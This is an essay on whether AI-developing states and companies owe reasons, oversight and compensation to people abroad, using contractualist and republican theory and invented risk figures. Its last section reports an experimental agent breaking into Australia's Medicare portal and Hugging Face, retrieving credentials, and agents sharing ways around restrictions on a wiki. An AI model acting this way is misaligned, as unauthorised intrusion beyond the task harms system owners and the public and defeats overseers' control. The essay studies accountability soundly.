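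A government can dominate outsiders even when it gives them good reasons. Suppose the US government has excellent reasons for its AI policy and patiently explains them to every other country. It still decides for itself whether the reasons are good enough, and it could stop explaining after the next election. Liberians would be like a slave whose master truthfully explains each morning why he won't beat her today. When Trump named a "high IQ" president as the only safeguard AI needed, he was asking outsiders to rely on the president's quality. A republican theorist would object to that even if every future president were brilliant.

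One might doubt that this is domination, because a master can choose which slave to strike, whereas no president can aim an accidental AI catastrophe at Liberia or would want one to happen. This difference makes the charge weaker for AI accidents than for AI weapons. But the government still controls whether people are exposed to the danger. It can permit a system on Monday and stop it on Tuesday, raising and then lowering the danger to people in Monrovia without having to consult anyone there.

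Another objection is that the republican view implies that every driver dominates every pedestrian, since any driver could choose to drive recklessly. Republicans can reply that the law controls drivers and that pedestrians help elect the lawmakers. Domination comes from power without such controls, so republicans can accept that people will always impose risks on each other. This also explains, better than the all-affected principle does, why AI policy differs from a change in interest rates, which governments can partly protect their countries against.

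### What control would take

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit set out conditions for people to control a power over them. Their influence must not depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the power, and it must be strong enough that they can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than a sign of a hostile will.

Influence that the other country can withdraw does not meet the conditions. Suppose the dam's operators invite the townspeople to a meeting each spring and lower the water whenever they ask. The town has influence and may be perfectly safe, but a new minister could cancel the meetings. Now suppose a treaty lets a joint river commission order the water lowered, and operators who disobey lose their licence in both countries. The town then has some control, even in a year when the commission turns down its request.

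A developer state could give outsiders this kind of control without letting them run its AI policy. It could accept a limit on risk that it can't change alone, let inspectors it didn't appoint check that it stays within the limit, and allow other countries to challenge its decisions before an outside body. The American offer to discuss a notification system with Beijing is much weaker, because either government could stop notifying the other when it had the most to hide.

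Control also requires some power to enforce it, and Pettit thought that weaker states could resist stronger ones by acting together and through international bodies. For AI, the states that control critical inputs to chip production are best placed to do this, since they could withhold them. Liberia has no such inputs, so it might escape Washington's power only to depend on the goodwill of the countries that supply Washington's chips. To free Liberia from domination, an alliance would have to give it standing of its own rather than a different protector.

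Americans could make the same complaint about a world regulator. Trump's description of global governance as "coercion and dominance" is a republican objection if taken seriously, and Pettit would not dismiss it, since he counts international agencies among the possible dominators. A republican would therefore want strict limits on the regulator as well. Goodin (2010) argues in *Global democracy* that countries which became democracies usually limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before they gave everyone a vote. Outsiders might similarly get inspections and appeals much sooner than they get a vote.

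### Whether a say is a veto

One worry about giving outsiders a say is that any one of them could then stop American AI, as would be the case if every country had to agree. The UN has 193 member states. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing a given project, perhaps because of an unrelated quarrel, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14 percent, so even a project that almost every country wanted would usually fail.

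Under majority rule the same project would almost certainly go ahead, and the countries that lost the vote would still have had their say. So the objection counts against requiring unanimity, but very few people who think outsiders are owed a say want that requirement.

Countries that don't build advanced AI will outnumber those that do for a long time, so under majority rule they could outvote the developers every time. Abizadeh noted that participation on equal terms rules out letting a permanent majority impose its will on a permanent minority without giving reasons. A fair procedure that gave outsiders a share in the decision would therefore have to require them to justify to Americans the limits they vote for, just as Americans owe them a justification for the risk.

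### Voting on another country's economy

Americans would have about 4 percent of the votes if everyone alive voted on AI. They could reasonably ask why the other 96 percent should decide what happens to American jobs and investments.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin answers that they shouldn't. He proposes a higher tier of government with authority only over matters that concern people across borders, while each country keeps its own voters for everything else. Federal countries already work like this. He had argued earlier, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), that anyone may in principle vote, but that even an ideal democracy would limit what they may vote on.

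The line is harder to draw for AI than for most things, because a decision to train a more capable model affects both growth and danger. Decisions about the dam also affect both, though. If the river commission sets a maximum water level, it makes electricity more expensive upstream, but it has no authority to set the price or decide which factories receive power. An international body could likewise set a ceiling on catastrophic risk and let each developer state choose how to stay below it.

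Outsiders might set the ceiling too low, since they would lose little by doing so. To test this, suppose, as in the earlier discussion of American self-interest, that Americans would receive 40 percent of the benefits of AI and suffer 4 percent of the loss in a catastrophe, and that each group looks after only itself.

| Who decides | Share of benefits | Share of loss | Highest risk accepted, compared with an impartial government |
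|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alone | 40% | 4% | 10 times as high |
| Outsiders alone | 60% | 96% | about 0.6 times as high |
| Everyone, counted equally | 100% | 100% | the same |

Outsiders would be somewhat too cautious, because they would ignore what Americans stood to gain. A world vote would come out closer to their figure than to the impartial one, since they would have most of the votes. But their mistake would be much smaller than the one Americans would make by ignoring outsiders. This depends on the invented figure of 40 percent for outsiders' share of the benefits. If they got less than about 4 percent, their mistake would be the larger one. At 3 percent, they would accept only about a thirtieth of the risk that an impartial government would, while Americans would accept about 24 times as much as that government. Developer states that want outsiders to vote for reasonable limits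 therefore have a strong reason to share the gains.

Goodin's defence of one vote per person also has a gap when applied to AI risk. He argues that a government deals with many matters, so someone with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. He concedes that this doesn't work for a body with a single task, such as a water board, and a body that dealt only with AI risk would have a single task too. Its members could justify equal votes on the danger, where stakes are roughly equal, but would find it harder to justify them on the burdens of avoiding it, where stakes are less equal.

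### Whether voting makes a catastrophe less likely

A much more radical objection is that giving people a say could lead to their deaths. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) argue that even within one country, Rawls's theory does not clearly require democracy once we take existential risk into account. Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would insist on equal political rights, including an equal vote. But they would also want principles they could want all earlier generations to have followed, and no generation would want its ancestors to have followed principles that led to extinction.

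Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always makes extinction least likely, for reasons that political scientists have studied for decades. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so it isn't worth most people's time to learn much about policy or to correct their political beliefs. Politicians want to win the next election, so they prefer benefits that voters can see soon, even when those benefits harm later generations. Existential risks are particularly easy to neglect because they are often complex and remote. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people behind the veil have reason to permit experiments with some undemocratic political systems.

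They illustrate this with a man called Forrest, who has a few minutes to bet on several races of different kinds. He knows little about the horses, but he has just seen one of them limp past with three legs in casts. Although he can't be sure the others are any better, he would be unwise to promise to back the lame horse in every race.

Porter and Gibbons don't claim that democracy is worse than the alternatives, and they allow that other considerations, such as Rawls's argument that equal rights support citizens' self-respect, could outweigh theirs. Even so, if voters in one country handle these risks badly, adding several billion more voters seems unlikely to help.

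Part of the answer is that their argument does not favour the present arrangement. Voters in Ohio have no more reason than voters in Lagos to study computer science before an election. If ignorance is a reason against a world vote, it is equally a reason against leaving the decision to American voters. The argument instead supports giving the decision to experts, who could come from any country. Short-sightedness may also matter less for AI than for an asteroid strike in a million years, because a politician who expects a catastrophe within her own term has strong reason to care about it. Widening the vote would also correct at least one bias, since outsiders bear most of the loss and would vote accordingly.

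Porter and Gibbons accept that we can't learn which political system prevents extinction by waiting to see which one fails. The experiments they recommend also can't be confined to one country. A developer state that hands its AI policy to an unelected council is testing that council on people abroad, so they have as strong a claim to be heard about the experiment as they had about the AI.

Their objection still succeeds against anyone who thinks a say matters more than safety. Suppose we knew that an unaccountable council would run a 1-in-2,000 risk of killing all eight billion people, while a world assembly would run a 1-in-1,000 risk. Choosing the assembly would mean four million more expected deaths. Most outsiders would surely prefer the council, and a republican who told them to value their independence more highly would not be speaking for them. In practice nobody knows these numbers,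 and a council that answered to no one could hide evidence that it was the more dangerous option. That uncertainty is a clearer reason to give outsiders the power to inspect and object than to give them a vote on each decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued that much writing on AI governance asks only whether rules lead to good outcomes. They held that legitimate global governance also needs a democratic minimum in how people make the rules, and concluded that much of what exists lacks it. On this view, even the safest possible council would lack legitimacy if it didn't meet that minimum, but this doesn't settle how much danger we should accept to meet it.

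In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) likewise treat fair procedures and fair outcomes as separate tests. They report that international organisations launched 166 initiatives on AI between 2015 and 2021, more than the 154 from national authorities. More international rules don't necessarily give outsiders more influence. Liberia belongs to UNESCO, but UNESCO's 2021 recommendations on AI ethics aren't binding. Liberia had no vote on the EU's AI Act, which binds companies that sell in Europe.

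## Which reasons could outsiders accept?

Outsiders, or officials acting for them, have to judge the reasons for running an AI risk. Governments and companies mostly offer five reasons: that everyone will share the benefits, that AI will protect people from other dangers, that they can pay for any harm, that people would agree to the risk if asked, and that a rival would build the system anyway. Some of these are much less convincing to a woman in Monrovia than to an official in Washington.

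### A principle nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon worked out a way of testing a reason from each person's position. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he held that an action is wrong if any set of general rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Philosophers call this view contractualism. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains it with a case in which killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. The test runs roughly as follows:

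1. Compare a rule that permits the killing with a rule that forbids it.
2. Find the strongest objection that any single person could make to each rule on her own behalf. Bob objects to the first rule because he would die. Each of the others objects to the second because she would be slightly uncomfortable.
3. Do not add the objections together, however many people share them.
4. Nobody can reasonably reject a rule if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Bob's objection is by far the strongest, so killing him is wrong.

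A utilitarian would add up the discomforts, and with enough people they would outweigh Bob's life. Citizenship also does not affect the test, since Bob's objection is the same whatever his nationality. Like public reason, the test does not depend on actual consent, because it is based on the objections that anyone in a certain position would have reason to make.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

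Bob's death is certain, but an AI system might kill nobody, and contractualists disagree about how to count an objection to a harm that may never happen. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) presents the dispute through a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors choose one of two vaccines and give it to all of them. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

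*Ex ante* contractualists judge a risk before anyone knows the outcome, and weigh each objection by how likely the harm is. They choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. *Ex post* contractualists look at the outcome they expect, in which about a thousand children die from the second vaccine. Any one of those children has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg, so they choose the first vaccine, although a parent thinking only of her own child would have good reason to choose the second.

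James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, calls this a dilemma. The *ex post* view makes it hard to justify most public policy, even allowing air travel, since a piece of an aircraft will eventually fall on someone. But on the *ex ante* view, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. James prefers the *ex ante* view, and Scanlon, who first held the *ex post* view, later moved towards it.

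Rüger rejects Frick's version of the *ex ante* view because of cases like this one. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of thin glass and 25 of thick glass. He will either shoot at the thin box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25. The thick glass would stop the bullets, but it would shatter and disfigure the people behind it. If you can see who is in the thin box, both kinds of contractualist will tell you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being the one in the thin box, and the *ex ante* view tells you to let the villain kill whoever it is. Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see who will die should make this right.

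Extinction would kill everyone, so it would not single anyone out. But a pandemic might kill mostly people in crowded cities with few hospitals, and a government could make that risk look more acceptable by not finding out whom it threatened. Anyone who applies the *ex ante* test to AI should therefore also require governments to find out who is most at risk.

*Ex ante* contractualists also disagree about what counts as a probability. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that only objective risk, not mere ignorance, should weaken an objection. This could matter a great deal for AI, because engineers may finish training a model without knowing whether it has dangerous aims. Whether it has them is already settled, so on this view the engineers' ignorance would not weaken an outsider's objection.

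### An invented programme

This example uses invented figures. A country of 340 million people is considering an AI programme that would add 1 percentage point to everyone's risk of death, at home and abroad. The programme would also produce new medicines that would lower the risk of death by 2 percentage points for people at home and by an average of 0.5 points for the 7.86 billion people abroad.

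| | Risk added by the programme | Risk removed by the medicines | Overall change in risk | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million people at home | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point lower | about 3.4 million saved |
| 7.86 billion people abroad | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points higher | about 39 million lost |

Everyone at home gains, so a vote there would pass even if people thought only of themselves. An American regulator might also approve. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, notes that an order President Reagan issued in 1981, which later presidents reaffirmed, directs agencies to maximise net benefits "to society". The programme meets that standard if society means the people at home, but not if it means everyone, because the programme causes about 36 million more deaths worldwide than it prevents.

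Morgan-Knapp proposes the stricter standard that regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. His example is drilling for shale gas near his home. The drilling might do more good than harm overall, but he would sell no drilling rights and would bear a risk to his health, so he thinks he could reasonably object. Most people abroad could make the same objection to the AI programme.

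Scanlon's rule about burdens creates a difficulty here because it compares individual objections one to one. Cancelling the programme would deny each person at home a 1-point improvement in her chances, while going ahead would reduce the chances of each person abroad by only half a point. The rule therefore favours the people at home, even though the expected loss from the programme is tens of millions of lives.

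One way out is a third option, in which the country runs the programme and shares the medicines. If it can copy them cheaply and send them abroad, people at home keep almost everything they gained and nobody abroad has to lose. Outsiders can then reasonably reject a programme that doesn't share the medicines, because sharing them would not burden anyone much. Endörfer describes contractualists making the same kind of argument about air travel, that people under the flight paths can reject uncompensated flights if compensated ones are possible.

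If sharing is impossible, the answer depends on whether making someone worse off is harder to justify than failing to make someone better off. Most people think it is. It would be wrong for a man to drive an armoured lorry to work if doing so lowered his own risk of death by one percentage point but raised each neighbour's by half a point, even though he has more at stake than any one of them. A government that imposes a risk on people abroad to improve its own citizens' chances is in much the same position.

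The *ex post* view, which critics usually find too strict, seems to permit the programme. The result depends on whether the extra deaths would come separately or all at once. If the programme worked like pollution, it would almost certainly kill somebody, and an *ex post* contractualist would give that person's objection full weight. But an AI catastrophe would more likely kill either nobody or everyone. Endörfer suggests giving an objection its full weight only when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer the harm. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies falls far below that threshold, so contractualists may discount it. Cancelling the programme would meet the threshold, because some people would almost certainly die without the medicines.

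That is a good reason not to use the *ex post* view for AI catastrophes. Francis argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (2024) that the most popular versions of both views go wrong about small risks to many people. For AI, though, the *ex ante* view at least takes into account the extra danger to each person.

Neither view gives much weight to people in the distant future. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that, on both views, efforts to prevent catastrophes typically satisfy only very weak claims held by these people. A contractualist case against running AI risks therefore has to rest mainly on the objections of the eight billion people alive now.

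### Sharing the benefits

In the example, outsiders would break even if the medicines lowered their risk by a full point, half the reduction people at home get. The medicines now lower it by only half a point. The home country could not make up the difference by giving away some of its own medicines, because the programme saves about 46 million lives in all but causes about 82 million deaths. It would have to produce more medicine for people abroad or make the programme safer. If the added risk fell to half a point, outsiders would break even with the medicines they already get. Morgan-Knapp recommends the same two methods for risky industries, strict safety standards and sending some of the benefits to the people who would otherwise lose.

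Even an average of 1 point would not satisfy everyone. If half the people abroad got 2 points and the other half got nothing, the average would be 1, but a Kenyan farmer in the second half would bear the full risk for no benefit.

Someone who cared only about the total number of lives would approve at a slightly lower threshold, once people abroad got about 0.96 points, because the gains at home would then offset the losses abroad. The two standards are close here because outsiders make up 96 percent of the people at risk.

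Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue for sharing the benefits of AI on grounds of fairness. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company somewhere builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, she bears part of the risk whether or not she agrees to the project. They call her exposure a risk externality, after the economic term for a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

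Sharing might cost the developer state very little. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year. They also imagine a state so rich that it could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its output. Such a state would have almost no objection to a rule requiring it to share, while the girl would have a very strong objection to a rule that let it refuse.

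Her difficulty is that the benefits would come only after the AI had succeeded, from a state that might no longer need anything from her country. American officials have said they want allies and partners to share in the benefits, but she can't hold them to that. Outsiders could therefore reasonably ask for terms that bind the developer state before it runs the risk. For example, it could place shares of its AI companies in an international trust now, while other countries still have something to bargain with.

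### Protection from other dangers

Another kind of benefit is safety. Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist, wrote in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. He calls this figure his "Faust parameter". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, discusses it in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He puts the actual risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that it is lower before they release a system.

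Aaronson's reason is the kind of reason outsiders could accept, because preventing an asteroid strike or a pandemic protects Liberians as well as Americans. If other dangers carried a 5 percent chance of extinction this century and AI halved it, AI would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and add 2, leaving everyone, including the woman in Monrovia, half a point safer.

But she should also ask whether waiting would give her the protection at a lower risk. If a ten-year delay let engineers halve the danger from AI, the risk would fall from 2 points to 1, and the world would lose only about a tenth of the protection, or 0.25 points. She would then be 1.25 points safer instead of 0.5. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a similar argument for developing AI slowly, until the existential risk is negligible. They suggest a level below 0.001 percent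 per century, which is two thousand times lower than Aaronson's.

Not every outsider would gain from waiting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who want AI to save their own lives have a reason to prefer a fast path. Someone in Lagos with a fatal disease might not live through a ten-year delay. Her objection to waiting is as serious as any healthy person's objection to the risk, and those who choose delay owe her an answer too. Developers could partly answer her by continuing work on low-risk medical systems while holding back the most dangerous AI.

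Outsiders also need to know whether a figure like 2 percent covers one release or all of them. Häggström warns that if a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one new model, it seems equally acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model. If each release carried a separate 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have a less than even chance of surviving 35 of them. By defending each release separately, a government could justify a total risk it would never defend openly.

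### Why compensation fails for extinction

Governments often permit dangerous activities on condition that somebody pays for the damage. Endörfer discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but loses an arm to a piece of falling aircraft. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Airlines could pay each of them 50 cents in advance, or pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt. About ten people will be hurt, so both schemes should cost about $5 million.

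Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view gives no reason to prefer the second scheme, because both schemes are worth the same to each person beforehand. He finds this callous, because nobody could decently tell Jeb that 50 cents had settled the matter.

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that full compensation leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. By that standard, $500,000 might come close to fully compensating Jeb for his arm. Endörfer counts death as a harm that nobody can compensate. After a fatal airline accident, a court can still make the airline support the victim's children, but extinction would leave nobody to pay compensation or receive it.

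The remaining option is to pay people in advance. Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging payment for the risk itself, especially where full payment after the harm is impossible because the victim is dead or the person responsible can't afford it. They caution that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

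If people wanted $10,000 each to accept an extra 1-in-100 chance of death, paying everyone abroad would cost about $79 trillion, nearly as much as the world economy produced in 2017. A developer state could make a cheaper offer by promising future wealth, but that is benefit-sharing again and would be just as hard to enforce.

Payment also does not replace permission. Endörfer imagines someone who aims a six-chambered gun with five bullets in it at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once, and fully compensates him if he is hit. This is clearly wrong even if the money makes up for the injury. The stranger could have sold his consent, perhaps at a very high price, but the shooter gave him no chance to refuse. Likewise, people in Monrovia who are sent money for bearing AI risks, with no right to refuse the arrangement, have not sold their consent.

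### Consent that nobody asked for

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing the passengers. The driver at least asks the family in the back seat. Häggström remarks that when Altman was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5, he had asked very few of the eight billion people concerned, and perhaps none.

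Asking every affected person for individual consent would not work. In medicine, informed consent includes a right to refuse, and Häggström cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that consent without this right should not be called informed consent. If everyone on Earth had this right, any one person could stop any large project. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population, given in elections that centre on AI risk and by voters who understand it. He thinks no such elections have taken place. Even if the United States held one, the result would not show whether Liberians agreed.

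Outsiders' use of AI does not show that they accept its risks, though a developer might argue that it does. Hansson's standard for acceptable risks, which Morgan-Knapp quotes, gives the developer some support, because it says that a person accepts a practice of risk-taking by making use of its advantages. But the woman in Monrovia would be in exactly the same danger if she stopped using a chatbot tomorrow, so her use shows only that she finds it useful. Hansson also requires that the practice seek justice and work to her advantage, and that she have as much influence over her exposure as anyone with a similar exposure can have without losing the benefits. An American voter exposed to the same danger has much more influence than she does.

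The developer might instead presume that people would agree if asked. Doctors presume this when they operate on an unconscious patient, because she can't answer and the operation is for her own good. Outsiders can answer, and the programme in the example would leave most of them worse off. According to Häggström, polls suggest that most people, at least in the West, want to slow the race towards superintelligence.

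Presuming that people abroad consent also adds nothing to the other reasons. If a policy improves everyone's chances, a government can defend it by showing this. If the policy makes people worse off, they would probably refuse, and the presumption is false.

### "A rival would build it anyway"

A country developing AI can concede all this and still argue that holding back would not help outsiders, because its rival would go ahead. The following figures, also invented, show the effects on a person when two other countries can each build a powerful AI system.

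| | Added risk | Risk removed by benefits | Overall change for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one builds | 0.95 points | 0.4 points | 0.55 points worse |
| Both build | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points worse |

Once one country is building, most of the danger exists. A second programme adds only 0.05 points of risk and brings 0.1 points of benefit. Each government can therefore truthfully tell Liberia that, given the other's programme, its own makes Liberians 0.05 points better off. Yet the two programmes together leave every Liberian half a point worse off than if neither country had built.

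Both governments reach this result by treating the other's decision as fixed, although each is building partly because the other is. Bostrom and colleagues exclude this type of reasoning from their proposals. They note that if two parties each have a stronger reason than usual to harm the other, one could state a general policy of attacking each other more, but nobody would want everyone to follow it. Häggström compares AI developers who reason this way to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He accepts that the thought "someone else will" helps explain why companies race, but denies that it excuses them.

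How likely, then, is the rival to build if the first country holds back? Call this probability *p*, and assume the rival certainly builds if the first country does. Building leaves outsiders 0.5 points worse off, while holding back leaves them 0.55 × *p* points worse off on average. Building is better for them only if

0.55 × *p* > 0.5,

which means that *p* must be above about 91 percent. If restraint had even a 10 percent chance of persuading the rival to hold back too, outsiders would do slightly better with restraint. The exact threshold depends on the invented figures, but it will be high whenever a second programme helps outsiders much less than two cancelled programmes would.

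The history of the AI companies gives some reason to doubt that rivals' decisions are fixed. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Others started OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. People who distrusted a rival thus kept creating more rivals. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI was not locked into a race. Häggström also thinks Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world.

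A rival can also disappear while the project it justified continues. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German atomic bomb. By the first test, in July 1945, Germany had surrendered. The physicists who had studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere thought it very unlikely, but they still recommended further work in their report. The United States still had other reasons to continue, because it was at war with Japan.

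The argument from rivals is sound when the rival would build its system regardless of what the first country did, and when a second programme would leave outsiders better off than the rival's programme alone. Both conditions might hold if a government intent on conquest were close to building a dangerous system and a defensive system could block its attacks. The argument would then justify only the defensive system, and only while the threat lasted, as with the nuclear weapons Rawls allowed.

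A developer state can also test its claim that the rival won't stop by publicly offering to halt its own programme if the rival does the same and both admit inspectors. If the rival refuses, outsiders have some evidence that the claim is true. If the rival accepts and the inspectors can do their work, the developer state can no longer use the rival to justify continuing. If the developer state never makes the offer, outsiders have little reason to believe that it had no choice.

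## Whether a company owes reasons to people abroad

Only a government can offer to halt a national AI programme. But the people who know what an AI system has done usually work for the company that built it, and they may learn of a danger to another country weeks before any government does. If the company is directly accountable to people abroad, it should tell them about the danger itself and defend what it did. If it is accountable to them only through states, it should deal with the government that permits its work and the governments that buy from it, and leave any warning or explanation to people abroad to those governments.

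### Two routes

Governments can insist on answers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, Senator Josh Hawley gave Altman until 1 October to respond to his questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). An Australian who wrote to Altman could not set him a deadline. Going through governments also gives each party a task it can do. Congress decides how much risk to allow, the company obeys, and American officials defend the decision abroad, so OpenAI's engineers never have to work out what a farmer in Kenya could reasonably accept.

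This protects foreigners only if the government asks on their behalf. Hawley answers to voters in Missouri. If each government should make laws for its own people, as Kratsios said, American officials have no duty to question an American company for the sake of Australians. The company may also influence the officials who are supposed to question it, much as Rawls complained that rich donors did.

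The case for a company answering people abroad directly is that it made the decision and has the facts. If a chemical plant leaks into a river, its manager should phone the town downstream, even in another country, rather than leave the call to a foreign ministry. Rawls's duty of mutual respect also supports this, since it falls on individuals, including executives.

### An argument from climate change

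Rawls required officials, but not companies, to explain themselves to other peoples. In *On the Public Reason of the Society of Peoples* (*Public Reason*, 2010), the political theorist Alexander Brown argued that this was too narrow. His example is climate change. A government's energy policy and an oil company's decisions about what to produce both affect people all over the world, so he argued that both the government and the company should offer reasons that people in other countries could accept. He would extend the duty to environmental groups, research institutes and bodies such as the World Bank.

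Brown rejects two grounds for excusing companies and other private bodies from this duty. One is that it would stifle discussion. Rawls did not ask churches, universities and clubs at home to speak in public reasons, because people should be free to argue from whatever they believe. Brown replies that nobody would have to give up their own reasons. A Christian charity that works on climate change because it believes God made the world can keep saying so, as long as it eventually also offers reasons that its non-Christian hosts could accept.

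The other ground is that only states exercise political power, and public reason exists to justify that power. Brown thinks this underestimates the power of companies. A company can make major decisions and start projects in a place without the consent of the people who live there. It can also pressure governments and influence what the public believes.

Brown's reply to the second ground matters more for AI. If an Australian is owed reasons because a decision endangers her, it shouldn't matter whether an official or an executive made it.

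It is less clear when a company's duty would apply. Brown attaches it mainly to public political forums, and Altman and Amodei were in one when they addressed the Security Council. He thinks company representatives who support proposals at such meetings should declare whether protecting profits is among their reasons. Such a declaration would have been relevant for Altman, since an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* says OpenAI is preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing. But a company makes its decisions about testing a new model in private, without foreign governments present, so it is unclear whether the duty covers those decisions.

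For decisions like that, the more useful part of Brown's account is what he calls the minimum requirement, to "go public" with relevant information and changes of policy. His example is BP, which in 2004 changed how it estimated its carbon dioxide emissions without telling the public. The change roughly halved the figure it reported.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has an online portal for Medicare statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's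 account of what the model did when it had trouble finding the figure.

The model tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read source code, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, and that the model was looking for the original figure throughout.

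Nobody at OpenAI or in Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July led the company to review earlier tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August. The company then waited almost a month. It later said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

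During those weeks OpenAI also kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents had used a German programming wiki to swap ways of getting around restrictions. After Reuters broke that story in early September, the company said that it and others needed to be more transparent, as Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach, at 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September. It sent the five-paragraph email to an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public.

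Much of what happened next became public on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Agency staff, who checked the inbox once a day, found the email on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny, citing reports in the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

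The breach therefore went unnoticed for roughly 54 days, OpenAI knew about it for another 29 without telling Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Bot Mutiny also reports that Richard Marles, acting prime minister for part of September, said Altman had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier that month. Altman's security team knew about the breach by mid-August, but Marles's statement doesn't prove that Altman did.

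Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York, the same week Altman spoke to the Security Council. He called it "unacceptable". Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that he also criticised how long OpenAI had taken and its use of a general mailbox. Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

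Albanese was thus complaining partly about the breach and partly about how OpenAI told Australia. The second complaint is fair, because OpenAI had been dealing with Australia at a high level for months and could have found a better address than a public inbox. In December, OpenAI (2025) had launched a national programme called OpenAI for Australia, with a statement from Altman. But the Australian government was mostly responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

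### What Australia received

A government might owe four things: an explanation, a justification, a say and a remedy. Australia received an explanation first, in parts, from OpenAI. According to the email of 10 September, the company's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

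The public account of what happened at the other agencies changed too. On 24 September Marles said that OpenAI's agents had used three other Australian websites normally, to read public information. Four days later OpenAI described failed attempts to get past access controls at one of them and the use of an exposed access key at another. The company may have honestly reported what it had found each time. But Australia depended heavily on OpenAI's records to learn what its model had done, and ordinary Australians heard nothing until Albanese told them.

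OpenAI gave no justification before the test and only an incomplete one afterwards. It said that it sets such tasks to teach its models to find and interpret public information, so that they become more useful. Australians could accept this as a reason for the training, but it doesn't explain why the company gave an experimental model with fewer safeguards access to the live internet. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, so a safer test would probably have placed only a modest burden on the company. In Scanlon's terms, Australians could reasonably reject a rule that allowed the riskier test. OpenAI has not really argued otherwise, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response.

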